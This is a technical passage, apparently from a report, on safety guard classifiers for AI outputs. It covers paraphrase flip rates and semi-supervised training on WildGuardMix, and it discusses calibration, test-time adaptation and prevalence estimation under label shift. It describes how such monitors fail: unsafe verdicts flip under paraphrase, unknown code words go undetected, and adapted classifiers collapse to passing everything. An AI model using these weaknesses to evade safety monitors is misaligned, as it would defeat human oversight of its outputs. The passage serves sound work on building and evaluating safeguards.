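If an original and its paraphrase have the same true label but receive different verdicts, exactly one of the verdicts is wrong. If the verdicts agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Over many such pairs,

average error rate = ½ × share of pairs that disagree + share of pairs with two wrong verdicts

The average covers both originals and paraphrases. An operator can measure the first term without labels, but not the second. If 3% of pairs disagree, the average error rate is at least 1.5% and, judging from the verdicts alone, could be as high as 98.5%. Disagreement therefore proves that some verdicts are wrong, but agreement doesn't limit how many. The minimum assumes that paraphrasing preserves the true label. If as many as 2% of paraphrases change it, up to 2% of pairs could disagree with both verdicts right, and the minimum falls to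 0.5%.

Accuracy and consistency are separate goals, since a classifier that flags nothing is perfectly consistent but misses all unsafe content. *Consistent Text Categorization using Data Augmentation in e-Commerce* (2023) gives each goal its own term in the loss and notes that improving one may harm the other.

Pinneri and Louizos saw a mild form of this. When they used the average score of a set of paraphrases as the target, verdicts changed less often, partly because the guards had come to rate nearly everything as safe. They call this being robust "in a trivial sense", and accuracy fell slightly. The target based on percentiles, which they designed to avoid this, gave better results:

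| Guard | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

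The flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase received a different verdict from the original, averaged over three bands of confidence. Five of the six guards became more accurate, so consistency training can help. But ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate fell by four-fifths while its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, and it was still wrong on half of the test replies. Although flip rate and accuracy were measured on different datasets, a team that monitored only the flip rate would have thought this guard the best of the six.

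Before training, verdicts of "unsafe" were far less stable than verdicts of "safe". Among replies that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had a paraphrase that it rated safe, depending on the guard. Among replies confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase rated unsafe, for every guard. Stable "safe" verdicts can still include many misses, because an unsafe reply containing a code word that the guard doesn't recognise would also get a stable "safe" verdict.

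### A test on safety data

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) tested all three methods on safety classifiers in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, and knew of no earlier study that had applied semi-supervised learning to this task. They trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with about 180 million parameters, on WildGuardMix, a dataset with many jailbreak prompts. One classifier was trained on 77,013 prompts to judge prompts, and another on 34,038 prompt-reply pairs to judge replies.

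For each task they kept the labels of either 200 or 2,000 items, half of them harmful, and treated the rest as unlabelled. They repeated every run with three random choices of labelled items and reported the average F1 score for the harmful class.

Dinută and colleagues also compared two ways of altering a text. The first was back-translation through Russian, German, French or Romanian. They judged it inadequate because some back-translations barely changed the text while others, particularly those through Russian, changed it completely. For the second, they used versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B without the usual refusals. They asked these models to find words that might be harmful, replace them with others that kept the malicious intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest. This method is meant to avoid losing the harmful fragment, but it relies on the language models to recognise that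 fragment.

The F1 scores for prompts were as follows, where "LM" marks paraphrases written by a language model and "OpenAI" is OpenAI's moderation dataset:

| Training | WildGuardMix, 200 labels | OpenAI, 200 | Aegis 2.0, 200 | WildGuardMix, 2,000 labels | OpenAI, 2,000 | Aegis 2.0, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| FixMatch, back-translation | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.846 | 0.628 | 0.749 |
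| MarginMatch, back-translation | 0.767 | 0.518 | 0.570 | 0.836 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
| MultiMatch, back-translation | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.571 | 0.840 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| FixMatch, LM | 0.783 | 0.544 | 0.670 | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |
| MarginMatch, LM | 0.783 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.855 | 0.579 | 0.762 |
| MultiMatch, LM | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |

On WildGuardMix, MultiMatch with language-model paraphrases raised F1 from 0.748 to 0.795 with 200 labels and from 0.828 to 0.856 with 2,000. A classifier trained on all 77,013 labels reached 0.870, so with 2,000 labels the method closed two-thirds of the gap. But going from 200 to 2,000 labels without any unlabelled data raised F1 by 0.080, more than the 0.047 gained by adding the unlabelled data to 200 labels.

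With these paraphrases, the three methods differ by at most 0.012 on WildGuardMix, so the choice of paraphrase mattered more there than the elaborate filters did. The supervised classifier was trained without paraphrases, so paraphrasing the labelled prompts alone might also produce some of the gain, but the study did not test this.

### Transfer to other datasets

The OpenAI and Aegis 2.0 prompts were in neither the labelled nor the unlabelled training data, so they better show what happens when traffic differs from the training pool. With 2,000 labels, all six semi-supervised classifiers did worse than the supervised one on the OpenAI prompts. MultiMatch with language-model paraphrases, the best method on WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 0.585, compared with 0.659 for the supervised classifier. It scored about the same with 200 labels, so the other 1,800 did not help it on this dataset. On Aegis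 2.0 its F1 was 0.776, close to the supervised classifier's 0.769, while back-translation lowered F1 with every method.

The results for replies were also uneven:

| Training | WildGuardMix, 200 labels | XSTest, 200 | Aegis 2.0, 200 | WildGuardMix, 2,000 labels | XSTest, 2,000 | Aegis 2.0, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.566 | 0.689 | 0.641 | 0.632 |
| FixMatch, back-translation | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.640 | 0.693 | 0.550 | 0.621 |
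| MarginMatch, back-translation | 0.611 | 0.482 | 0.547 | 0.686 | 0.533 | 0.515 |
| MultiMatch, back-translation | 0.611 | 0.577 | 0.544 | 0.709 | 0.557 | 0.621 |
| FixMatch, LM | 0.604 | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.700 | 0.595 | 0.636 |
| MarginMatch, LM | 0.588 | 0.469 | 0.505 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| MultiMatch, LM | 0.607 | 0.563 | 0.538 | 0.704 | 0.672 | 0.683 |

With 2,000 labels, MultiMatch using language-model paraphrases did well on all three datasets, but with 200 labels, FixMatch using back-translation transferred best. Dinută and colleagues suggest that their small language models sometimes paraphrased the texts poorly, and that this noise did more damage when there were few labels.

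Their conclusion that semi-supervised learning outperforms supervised training on most of the benchmarks holds for the best method in each column, but an operator without labels for the traffic could not have picked that method. The results are less favourable when every method is counted. On WildGuardMix, the semi-supervised classifiers beat the supervised one in 22 of 24 comparisons over both tasks. On the other datasets, they did so in 14 of 24 comparisons with 200 labels and only 6 of 24 with 2,000.

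Dinută and colleagues suggest that the results on the OpenAI prompts may be weak because their model is small or because the unlabelled texts all came from one dataset. They recommend drawing unlabelled texts from several sources. An operator could go further and use live traffic as the unlabelled pool. The study doesn't show whether that would work, because its labelled and unlabelled items always came from the same dataset, and GPT models generated most of the text in it.

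A larger language model might also make this kind of training unnecessary. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) compares semi-supervised models built on smaller language models with GPT-4o, prompted without examples, on posts about disasters. The semi-supervised models beat GPT-4o on only some of the disasters.

### Rare harm and the limits of F1

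Harmful prompts are common in both the labelled items and the test set, so the results are weak evidence about traffic in which harm is rare. Sirbu and colleagues tested the same three methods on unbalanced classes, using film reviews. They trained on 1,000 labelled reviews of one class and 10 of the other, with ten times as many unlabelled reviews in the same proportions. The test error rates were 49.95% for FixMatch, 49.6% for MarginMatch and 49.2% for MultiMatch. Since the test reviews are half positive and half negative, error rates this close to 50% suggest that the classifiers put almost every review in the class that was common in training.

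A shortage of labels for the rare class doesn't fully explain this, because FixMatch's error was only 7.7% with 10 labelled reviews of each class and a balanced unlabelled pool. When the classes were unbalanced, an extra component designed for that case lowered the error to 45% at best. When the class that was rare among the labelled reviews was the common one among the unlabelled reviews, MultiMatch's error fell to 26%, but FixMatch and MarginMatch stayed at about 50%. Safety teams often have balanced labels and traffic that is almost entirely harmless, a combination that neither study tested.

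F1 also depends on prevalence. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier in the 100,000-item example has an F1 of 0.88 on a balanced test set and 0.42 on traffic that is 1% harmful. F1 on WildGuardMix therefore doesn't predict F1 on live traffic, even if the classifier transfers perfectly. F1 also doesn't show whether the drop on the OpenAI prompts came from more misses or more false alarms. Dinută and colleagues report no other measure, and because F1 depends only on the verdicts, their results can't show whether the classifiers' scores became better or worse calibrated.

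## What semi-supervised training does to calibration

Most of the evidence on how pseudo-labels and consistency penalties affect calibration comes from image benchmarks. There, both kinds of training can make a model more accurate but also more overconfident, because they reward confidence whether or not the prediction is right. Several remedies reduce the overconfidence. The one that came closest to calibrated scores used labelled images to measure the model's accuracy.

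### How accuracy and overconfidence rise together

Suppose a classifier gives its verdicts on 1,000 posts a confidence of 0.70, and 700 of them are right, so it is calibrated on these posts. The developer then trains it on its own verdicts. The training corrects 50 mistakes and raises the confidence of every verdict to 0.97:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.97 |
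| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 points | 22 points |
| Average loss against the classifier's own verdicts | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Average loss against the true labels | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The loss against the true labels has risen by nearly half, because the classifier now assigns almost full confidence to 250 wrong verdicts. Without labels, the developer sees only the second and fourth rows, which both seem to show improvement.

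If reviewers labelled posts on which the classifier is right 75% of the time, a quarter of their labels would differ from its verdicts, and the cross-entropy would be lowest at a confidence of 0.75. Pseudo-labels always match the verdicts that produced them, so the cross-entropy is lowest at a confidence of 1.

FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from one version of an item and trains on another, so the two can disagree. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, found that they seldom do. After some training, more than 80% of the unlabelled images in use received the same verdict on their weakly and strongly altered versions. For those images, the pseudo-label is simply the class that the strong version already favours. With two classes and a harm score of s for the strong version, the cost becomes

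−ln(max(s, 1 − s))

This quantity, the *min-entropy*, is lowest and highest at the same scores as the ordinary entropy in Arazo and colleagues' penalty, but it pushes uncertain scores much harder. At a score of 0.55, its slope with respect to the gap between the logits is 0.45, compared with 0.05 for ordinary entropy. FixMatch's threshold of 0.95 doesn't prevent this harder push, because it applies only to the weak version, and the strong version may still score 0.55. Mishra and colleagues argue that this reinforces early mistakes, which the model then rarely corrects.

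The effect is visible in the logits. Mishra and colleagues compared a supervised model, trained only on labelled images, with a semi-supervised one on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. For photographs of one class, the highest logit for any wrong class was about 7.5 in the supervised model and nearly 12.5 in the semi-supervised one.

### Confidence that hardly depends on accuracy

Mishra and colleagues compared FixMatch and two related semi-supervised methods, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, with a supervised model trained on the same few labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. FlexMatch and FreeMatch adjust the confidence threshold for each class. All three semi-supervised methods were more accurate than the supervised model but worse calibrated. With 200 labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 31.3% and an ECE of 27.8%. With 400 labels, its error rate was 19.4%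 and its ECE was 13.5%.

The earlier study *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Loh, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracy and ECE for FixMatch and for UDA, the consistency method of Xie and colleagues. The last column below adds accuracy and ECE. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so the sum is its mean confidence. Otherwise the sum is an upper limit on mean confidence.

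| Method on CIFAR-100 | Labels | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDA | 400 | 44.0% | 49.1% | 93.1% |
| FixMatch | 400 | 56.4% | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| UDA | 4,000 | 72.9% | 18.5% | 91.4% |
| FixMatch | 4,000 | 74.2% | 18.3% | 92.5% |
| UDA | 10,000 | 77.3% | 15.3% | 92.6% |
| FixMatch | 10,000 | 78.1% | 14.7% | 92.8% |

Accuracy varies by 34 percentage points, while the sum varies by less than two. If these models are overconfident throughout, as the earlier results suggest, a developer who saw a mean confidence of 93% could not tell whether the model was right 44% or 78% of the time.

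Loh and colleagues stress that better calibration goes with higher accuracy, which seems to conflict with the claim that training can improve one and harm the other. But if confidence stays near 93%, ECE falls by one point for every point that accuracy rises, so much of the correlation could result from this arithmetic. The correlation also comes from comparing models that have all had semi-supervised training, so it doesn't show whether that training made them better or worse calibrated than before.

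Confidence can also mislead during a single training run. Loh and colleagues tracked FixMatch and UDA with 400 labels and found that confidence on the unlabelled images kept rising while the accuracy of the accepted pseudo-labels fell, so someone monitoring only confidence would have seen no reason to stop training.

Large neural networks trained with full supervision are also overconfident, but less so. Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *CalibrateMix*, trained a model on all the labels in CIFAR-100 and measured an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 6.8%. FixMatch, with 100 labels per class, came fairly close in error, at 22.9%, but its ECE was 15.7%. They also found that FixMatch and FlexMatch predictions with a confidence above 90% were right less than 65% of the time on this dataset.

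### Entropy minimisation after deployment

*Entropy minimisation* trains a model to give confident answers on test inputs. Like sharpening, it makes the model more confident, but it lowers the entropy of the predictions directly instead of training the model to copy a sharpened target. Many methods of *test-time adaptation* use it to update a deployed model on each batch of unlabelled inputs as it arrives. A safety team that wanted its classifier to learn from live traffic might do the same.

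Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the effect with TENT, a widely used method that adjusts only a small set of parameters in the model's normalisation layers. They ran it on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur or snow. Even though every image in the test had the same type of noise, calibration error rose steadily as TENT updated the model, ending at three times its initial value.

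Nam and colleagues found that calibration was also unstable in a model they did not update. Its ECE fluctuated substantially as they changed the type of damage to the images. The ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the relation between confidence and accuracy differed markedly between the two groups, so a correction fitted to one would not have suited the other.

*COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result on ImageNet-C, a damaged version of a much larger set of photographs. TENT raised average accuracy from 39.8% to 52.8%, but confidence became slightly worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. A confidence threshold set to catch 95% of the errors would also have rejected 67.5% of the correct predictions before adaptation and 70.1% after it.

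The average also hides a failure on snowy images, where TENT lowered accuracy from 24.5% to 10.5%. In the typical failure Zhang and colleagues describe, accuracy improves briefly, then drops as the model comes to assign nearly everything to one class. Discarding the least confident images before each update didn't prevent this. A safety classifier that collapsed this way could pass everything, and the lack of flags on a dashboard would look like safe traffic.

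### Remedies during training

Mishra and colleagues add a penalty on large differences between logits:

λ × Σ max(0, largest logit − other logit − m)

The sum runs over the unlabelled items whose two versions receive the same verdict, and over the classes for each item. Logit differences up to the margin m add nothing to it. With m = 3 and two classes, logits of 5 and 1 differ by 4, which adds 1 to the sum. Confidence can reach 0.95 in this case before the penalty starts, so the developer's choice of m largely determines how confident the model can become.

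The penalty lowered ECE in all 18 combinations of method, dataset and number of labels, by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points, and reduced the error rate in 16 of them. It requires no labels from the target, but Mishra and colleagues reported results from the best checkpoint of each run, and finding that checkpoint requires labels.

Loh and colleagues instead replaced the model's last layer with a *Bayesian* one, which holds a distribution over its parameters rather than single values. The model samples several sets of parameters, averages their predictions, and accepts a pseudo-label only if the predictions vary little. This method also needs no target labels. With UDA and 400 labels on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 49.1% to 31.0%. Loh and colleagues weakened the sharpening in this version too, so the new layer may not account for the whole improvement.

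CalibrateMix, the method of Rahman and colleagues, adapts mixup, the blending of images and labels described earlier. It sorts images into easy and hard ones by their average margins during training. It then blends labelled images with pseudo-labelled images of the opposite difficulty, so every blend includes a true label. If an image labelled "cat" has a weight of 0.4 and an image pseudo-labelled "dog" has a weight of 0.6, the model trains towards 40% cat and 60% dog, so confidence near 100% in either class increases the loss.

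CalibrateMix lowered ECE in 28 of 30 comparisons with three semi-supervised methods, though often by less than a percentage point. With FixMatch on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 21.2% to 12.7% with 25 labels per class, but only from 35.9% to 35.4% with four. The true labels can come from source data, so CalibrateMix doesn't strictly need target labels, but in these tests the labelled and unlabelled images normally came from the same dataset. A version for text would have to blend the model's internal representations, because sentences can't be averaged word by word.

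Bae, Kim and Do (2025) designed CaliMatch for unlabelled data that include unfamiliar classes. After each pass through the training data, it sorts a labelled validation set into bins by confidence and measures the accuracy in each bin. If predictions with a confidence of about 0.97 are right 80% of the time, labelled training items with that confidence get a target of 0.80 instead of 1. The model also learns a temperature during training. The paper calls training on data with unfamiliar classes "safe" semi-supervised learning, but "safe" here does not refer to harmful content.

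CaliMatch had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than OpenMatch, a similar method without the calibration steps, when 60% of the unlabelled images belonged to unfamiliar classes. ECE fell from 11.5% to 2.9% on CIFAR-10, from 25.6% to 2.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.3% to 23.3% on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset on which the model was right less than half the time.

Adding accuracy and ECE again gives a rough idea of how each remedy works. The rows come from different experiments, so they don't rank the methods:

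| Remedy, on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit penalty on FixMatch, 200 labels | 68.7% → 72.4% | 27.8% → 21.6% | 96.5% → 94.0% |
| Bayesian layer on UDA, 400 labels | 44.0% → 59.7% | 49.1% → 31.0% | 93.1% → 90.7% |
| CalibrateMix on FixMatch, 2,500 labels | 70.1% → 71.7% | 21.2% → 12.7% | 91.3% → 84.3% |
| CaliMatch compared with OpenMatch | 65.7% → 68.6% | 25.6% → 2.5% | 91.3% → 71.1% |

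With the Bayesian layer, accuracy rose by almost 16 points while confidence barely changed. If the models are overconfident throughout, the rise in accuracy accounts for most of the fall in ECE. CaliMatch lowered confidence by about 20 points, to roughly the model's accuracy, which it could do because that accuracy had been measured using the validation labels.

The same dependence limits CaliMatch on live traffic. With a balanced validation set, it would produce the same inflated scores as a temperature fitted on a balanced benchmark. Calibrating it for the traffic would require validation labels from that traffic.

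Lowering confidence by a fixed amount needs no such measurement, but it can make a model underconfident. Rahman and colleagues tested *label smoothing*, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty on every item, on SoftMatch, another relative of FixMatch. With 25 labels per class on CIFAR-100, smoothing cut ECE from 19.6% to 7.9%. On CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, where SoftMatch was already fairly well calibrated, the same amount of smoothing raised ECE from 2.2% to 7.0%. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the model's error rate, which was 4.5%, so the smoothed model must have been underconfident on at least some images. An operator without labels wouldn't know whether smoothing had improved calibration or worsened it.

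### Conservative entropy minimisation

COME, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes the loss used in test-time adaptation and needs neither target labels nor source data. It adds a "don't know" option to the usual classes, whose share is the number of classes divided by the sum of the exponentials of the logits. For a guard with logits of 1.2 for "harmful" and 0.9 for "harmless", an ordinary softmax gives a harm score of 0.57, while COME gives shares of 40% to "harmful", 25% to "harmless" and 35% to "don't know". COME then minimises the entropy of all three shares, so the model can lower its loss by concentrating the shares on "don't know".

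An overconfident model would seldom use that option, so COME also stops the loss from directly changing the length of the logit vector. In the example, the length is √(1.2² + 0.9²), or 1.5. If the length stays at 1.5, the largest possible gap between the logits is 2.12 and the score can't exceed 0.89, however long the training lasts.

This limit is only as good as the original model's uncertainty estimates. If the logits start at 4 and 3, the logit vector has length 5 and the score can rise to 0.999. Zhang and colleagues want the classifier to become more confident on reliable items and stay cautious on doubtful ones, but the limit barely restrains a classifier that produces large logits for a text it misjudges.

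Replacing TENT's ordinary entropy loss with COME raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 61.2%, and accuracy on snowy images from 10.5% to 58.7%. With COME, a confidence threshold that caught 95% of the errors also rejected 66.5% of the correct predictions, compared with 70.1% for TENT's loss. This was only one point better than with no adaptation. COME therefore improved stability much more than it improved the usefulness of the confidence scores. The main results don't include ECE, so we can't tell from them whether predictions made with 80% confidence were correct 80% of the time.

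### Recalibrating the adapted model

A developer could also let the model become overconfident and correct its scores afterwards. TransCal and PseudoCal do this by choosing a temperature for the target data without using target labels.

TransCal estimates calibration error on the target traffic from labelled source data, giving more weight to source items that resemble the traffic. Suppose half the source items with a confidence of 0.90 are insults, which the classifier labels correctly 95% of the time, and half are veiled threats, which it labels correctly 65% of the time. Its accuracy on these source items is 80%. If the traffic contains four veiled threats for every insult at that confidence, the weighted estimate of accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65%, or 71%. The calculation fails under concept shift but is valid under covariate shift, provided the source data contain every kind of item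 found in the traffic and the developer can estimate the weights well.

PseudoCal works without source data. It blends pairs of target images, uses the model's own predictions as labels for the blends, and fits a temperature to them. This assumes that the model errs on the blends about as often as on the real images, which the unlabelled data doesn't guarantee.

Nam and colleagues compared both methods with an ordinary temperature fitted on source data and with their own method, SICL. They applied each correction to models adapted with several test-time methods, and gave TransCal access to source data. The table shows average ECEs, where "fixed" means one type of damage throughout and "changing" means the type varied over time.

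| Correction | CIFAR-10-C, fixed | CIFAR-10-C, changing | CIFAR-100-C, fixed | CIFAR-100-C, changing | ImageNet-C, fixed | ImageNet-C, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source temperature | 21.9% | 18.3% | 13.8% | 44.4% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| TransCal | 44.8% | 48.1% | 22.6% | 37.3% | 19.6% | 18.6% |
| PseudoCal | 13.9% | 15.4% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 14.8% | 10.9% |
| SICL | 7.7% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 10.7% | 8.4% |

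TransCal was worse than the source temperature with no correction for shift in five of the six columns. In one of the CIFAR-10-C settings, it left an ECE of 56.7% on a model that was right 77.1% of the time. Overconfidence could account for at most 22.9 points of that, because confidence can't exceed 100%. At least 33.8 points must therefore be underconfidence, so TransCal had chosen temperatures that were much too high.

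PseudoCal calibrated much worse on vision transformers than on convolutional networks, which its averages across architectures don't show. With fixed damage to CIFAR-10 images, its ECE averaged about 9% on convolutional networks, close to SICL's 7%, but 34% on transformers. The transformer figures are identical for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, so one pair may be a copying error. But with changing damage, PseudoCal's ECE on transformers was also above 25% on both datasets.

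SICL did best in every column. It makes 20 variants of an image inside the model by changing features associated with style, such as colour and texture, while trying to preserve the content. Its first estimate of confidence is the share of these variants that keep the original verdict. SICL then makes variants with distorted content and multiplies the estimate by the share whose verdict changes. If all 20 style variants keep the verdict and 18 of 20 content variants change it, the confidence is 0.90.

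In moderation, both steps of SICL could go wrong. If paraphrases replaced style changes, the first step would give high confidence to wrong verdicts on posts whose code words the classifier consistently misses. The second step would usually give near-zero confidence to correct verdicts on harmless posts, because scrambling their content usually leaves them harmless and the verdict unchanged. In the 100,000-item example, that could happen to most of the 97,220 passed items, although 99.8% of those verdicts are right.

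### When clearer separation helps

There is a good argument that semi-supervised training can improve calibration. Overconfidence can't push ECE above the error rate, so lowering the error rate also lowers this limit. If the cluster assumption holds and the source and target share their clusters, semi-supervised training can make errors rare enough to justify high confidence. Loh and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 labels fit this account. Plain pseudo-labelling reached 81.0% accuracy with an ECE of 19.7%, while FixMatch reached 95.7% accuracy with an ECE of 3.9%.

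Some moderation traffic probably behaves this way. If a spam campaign sends 5,000 slight variations of one template, and every one breaks the policy, raising their scores from 0.80 to 0.99 improves calibration. A reviewer could confirm the label by reading a few of the messages.

For rare harms, the limit on ECE is much less reassuring. Suppose semi-supervised training works well on the 100,000-item example, raising recall and halving the false-positive rate, but also makes the classifier confident about everything it flags:

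| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Items flagged | 2,780 | 1,840 |
| Precision | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Score of flagged items | 0.288 | 0.97 |
| Harmful items implied by all the scores | 1,000 | about 1,930 |
| ECE | 0% | 0.9% |

The classifier assigns 97% confidence to flags that are wrong more than half the time, and its scores imply almost twice as many harmful items as there are. This is despite an improvement in every measure of its verdicts and an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.9%.

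Image studies with unequal classes also suggest that calibration is harder when some classes are rare. Loh and colleagues trained FixMatch on versions of CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images labelled. When the most common class had 10 times as many images as the rarest, ECE was 7.3%. When it had 100 times as many, ECE was 26%, and their calibration-aware method lowered that only to 24%. The more unequal version also had fewer images in total, so imbalance may not be the only cause. Traffic with 1% harm has a similar ratio, 99 to 1, but a safety classifier has only two classes and its labelled data are often balanced, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The CivilComments and WildGuardMix results described earlier are for text, but they include only accuracies and F1 scores, which don't measure calibration.

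Moderation traffic also contains groups of similar texts with different labels, such as the posts from drug dealers and from a support forum in the earlier example. Training would tend to make the classifier give every text in such a group the same confident verdict. If 70% of the group broke the policy and the classifier scored every text at 0.99, its scores would be 29 percentage points too high on average.

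Even a classifier that separates the classes perfectly can become inaccurate and overconfident when the policy changes. If a classifier had reproduced every old label in CaseLaw with a mean confidence of 99%, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by 19 points after the policy revision. Training it further on its own verdicts could only have made it more confident in the old labels.

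## Estimating prevalence, calibration and accuracy under a stated assumption

An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and estimate its error rates on live traffic from an explicit assumption about how the traffic differs from the source data. Under label shift, the operator can estimate the prevalence of harm from the flag rate. Under covariate shift, the operator can reweight labelled source items until they resemble the traffic. Other estimators depend on the classifier becoming less confident where it makes more mistakes. When harm is rare, a small violation of the assumption can double an estimate, and the operator cannot detect this from the flag rate.

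### Prevalence from the flag rate

Under label shift, the recall and false-positive rate from the test set also hold on the traffic. The earlier formula,

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

then has only one unknown. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides leaves prevalence × (recall − false-positive rate) on the right, so

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

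Suppose a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 3,560 of 100,000 items. The estimated prevalence is (0.0356 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 2%. The operator can then estimate the full confusion matrix, including 1,600 harmful items caught and 400 missed, and calculate a precision of 45%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the formula to any number of classes. A guard that sorts texts into ten categories gives ten equations, one for each verdict i:

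share of traffic with verdict i = Σ P(verdict i | true class j) × share of traffic in class j

The sum runs over the classes j. The probabilities come from the source data, and the operator solves for the ten class shares. The method assumes label shift. It also requires that the source data include every class found in the traffic and that the equations have a single solution. With two classes, a single solution exists whenever recall differs from the false-positive rate. If these conditions hold, the method works even when the classifier is biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated. After submitting their paper, Lipton and his co-authors learned that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

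The estimate also depends on how precisely the operator knows the source error rates. If the false-positive rate of 2% comes from 2,000 harmless test items, its standard error is 0.31 percentage points, which adds a standard error of 0.40 points to the estimated prevalence. For a true prevalence of 1%, a 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 1.8%. Reducing the standard error of the prevalence estimate to 0.1 points would take about 32,000 labelled harmless items. Collecting more traffic would not remove this error, because the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove has separate terms for the size of the source sample and the size of the traffic sample.

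A new topic can also break the assumption. Suppose that prevalence is 1% and that players of a new shooting game write 1,000 harmless posts about killing their opponents, of which the classifier flags 800. It still flags 2% of the other 98,000 harmless items:

| | Label shift | New harmless topic |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 2% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2.79% |
| Harmful items flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
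| Harmless items flagged | 1,960 | 2,760 |
| Flag rate | 3.56% | 3.56% |
| Estimated prevalence | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 45% | 22% |

The estimate is correct in the first case and twice the true value in the second. A change of less than one percentage point in the false-positive rate causes the entire error because there are so many harmless items. Errors in recall matter much less. If recall had fallen from 80% to 70% while prevalence stayed at 1%, the formula would give 0.87%.

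### Correcting the scores for prevalence

An estimate of prevalence also allows the operator to correct the scores. Under label shift, every score's odds change by the same factor:

corrected odds = original odds × (odds of harm in the traffic / odds of harm in the source data)

A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. If the source data are half harmful and the traffic is 1% harmful, the odds are multiplied by 0.01/0.99, which gives corrected odds of 0.091 and a corrected score of 0.083. If the operator used the mistaken prevalence of 2% from the example above, the corrected score would be 0.155, almost twice as high.

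The correction also assumes that the original scores were calibrated on the source data. If the classifier was overconfident, and only 75% of the source items it scored at 0.90 were harmful, the correct score on the traffic would be 0.029, and the formula's 0.083 would be nearly three times that. A developer can reduce this error by fitting a temperature on the labelled source data before applying the correction.

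Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes a method from 2002, *expectation maximisation*, that estimates prevalence and corrects the scores together:

1. Start with the prevalence in the source data.
2. Correct every score in the traffic for the current estimate of prevalence.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
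4. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

In the running example, the scores calibrated on a balanced test set are 0.976 for the 2,780 flagged items and 0.169 for the 97,220 passed ones. The first four prevalence estimates from expectation maximisation are 19.2%, 7.0%, 3.6% and 2.4%, and further rounds bring the estimate down to the true prevalence of 1%. The final scores, 0.288 for flagged items and 0.002 for passed ones, are calibrated on this traffic. Expectation maximisation assumes label shift, whereas batch calibration assumes an average score of 0.5.

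### LaSCal

An operator may want to know how badly calibrated the existing scores are before changing them. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, estimate the calibration error on unlabelled traffic under label shift. Their method sorts items into bins by score and estimates the share of harmful items in each bin:

estimated share = ω × (harmful source items in the bin / all source items) / (traffic items in the bin / all traffic items)

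The weight ω is the prevalence in the traffic divided by the prevalence in the source data, and it can be estimated with a method such as that of Lipton and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 source items are harmful and have scores in the bin around 0.90, and 2,400 of 100,000 traffic items fall in the same bin. If the prevalence is 50% in the source data and 1% in the traffic, ω is 0.02, and the estimated share of harmful items among the traffic in that bin is 0.02 × 0.10 / 0.024, or 0.083. This matches the corrected score calculated above. The gap between the score of 0.90 and the estimated share is 0.82, and averaging such gaps over the traffic gives the estimated calibration error.

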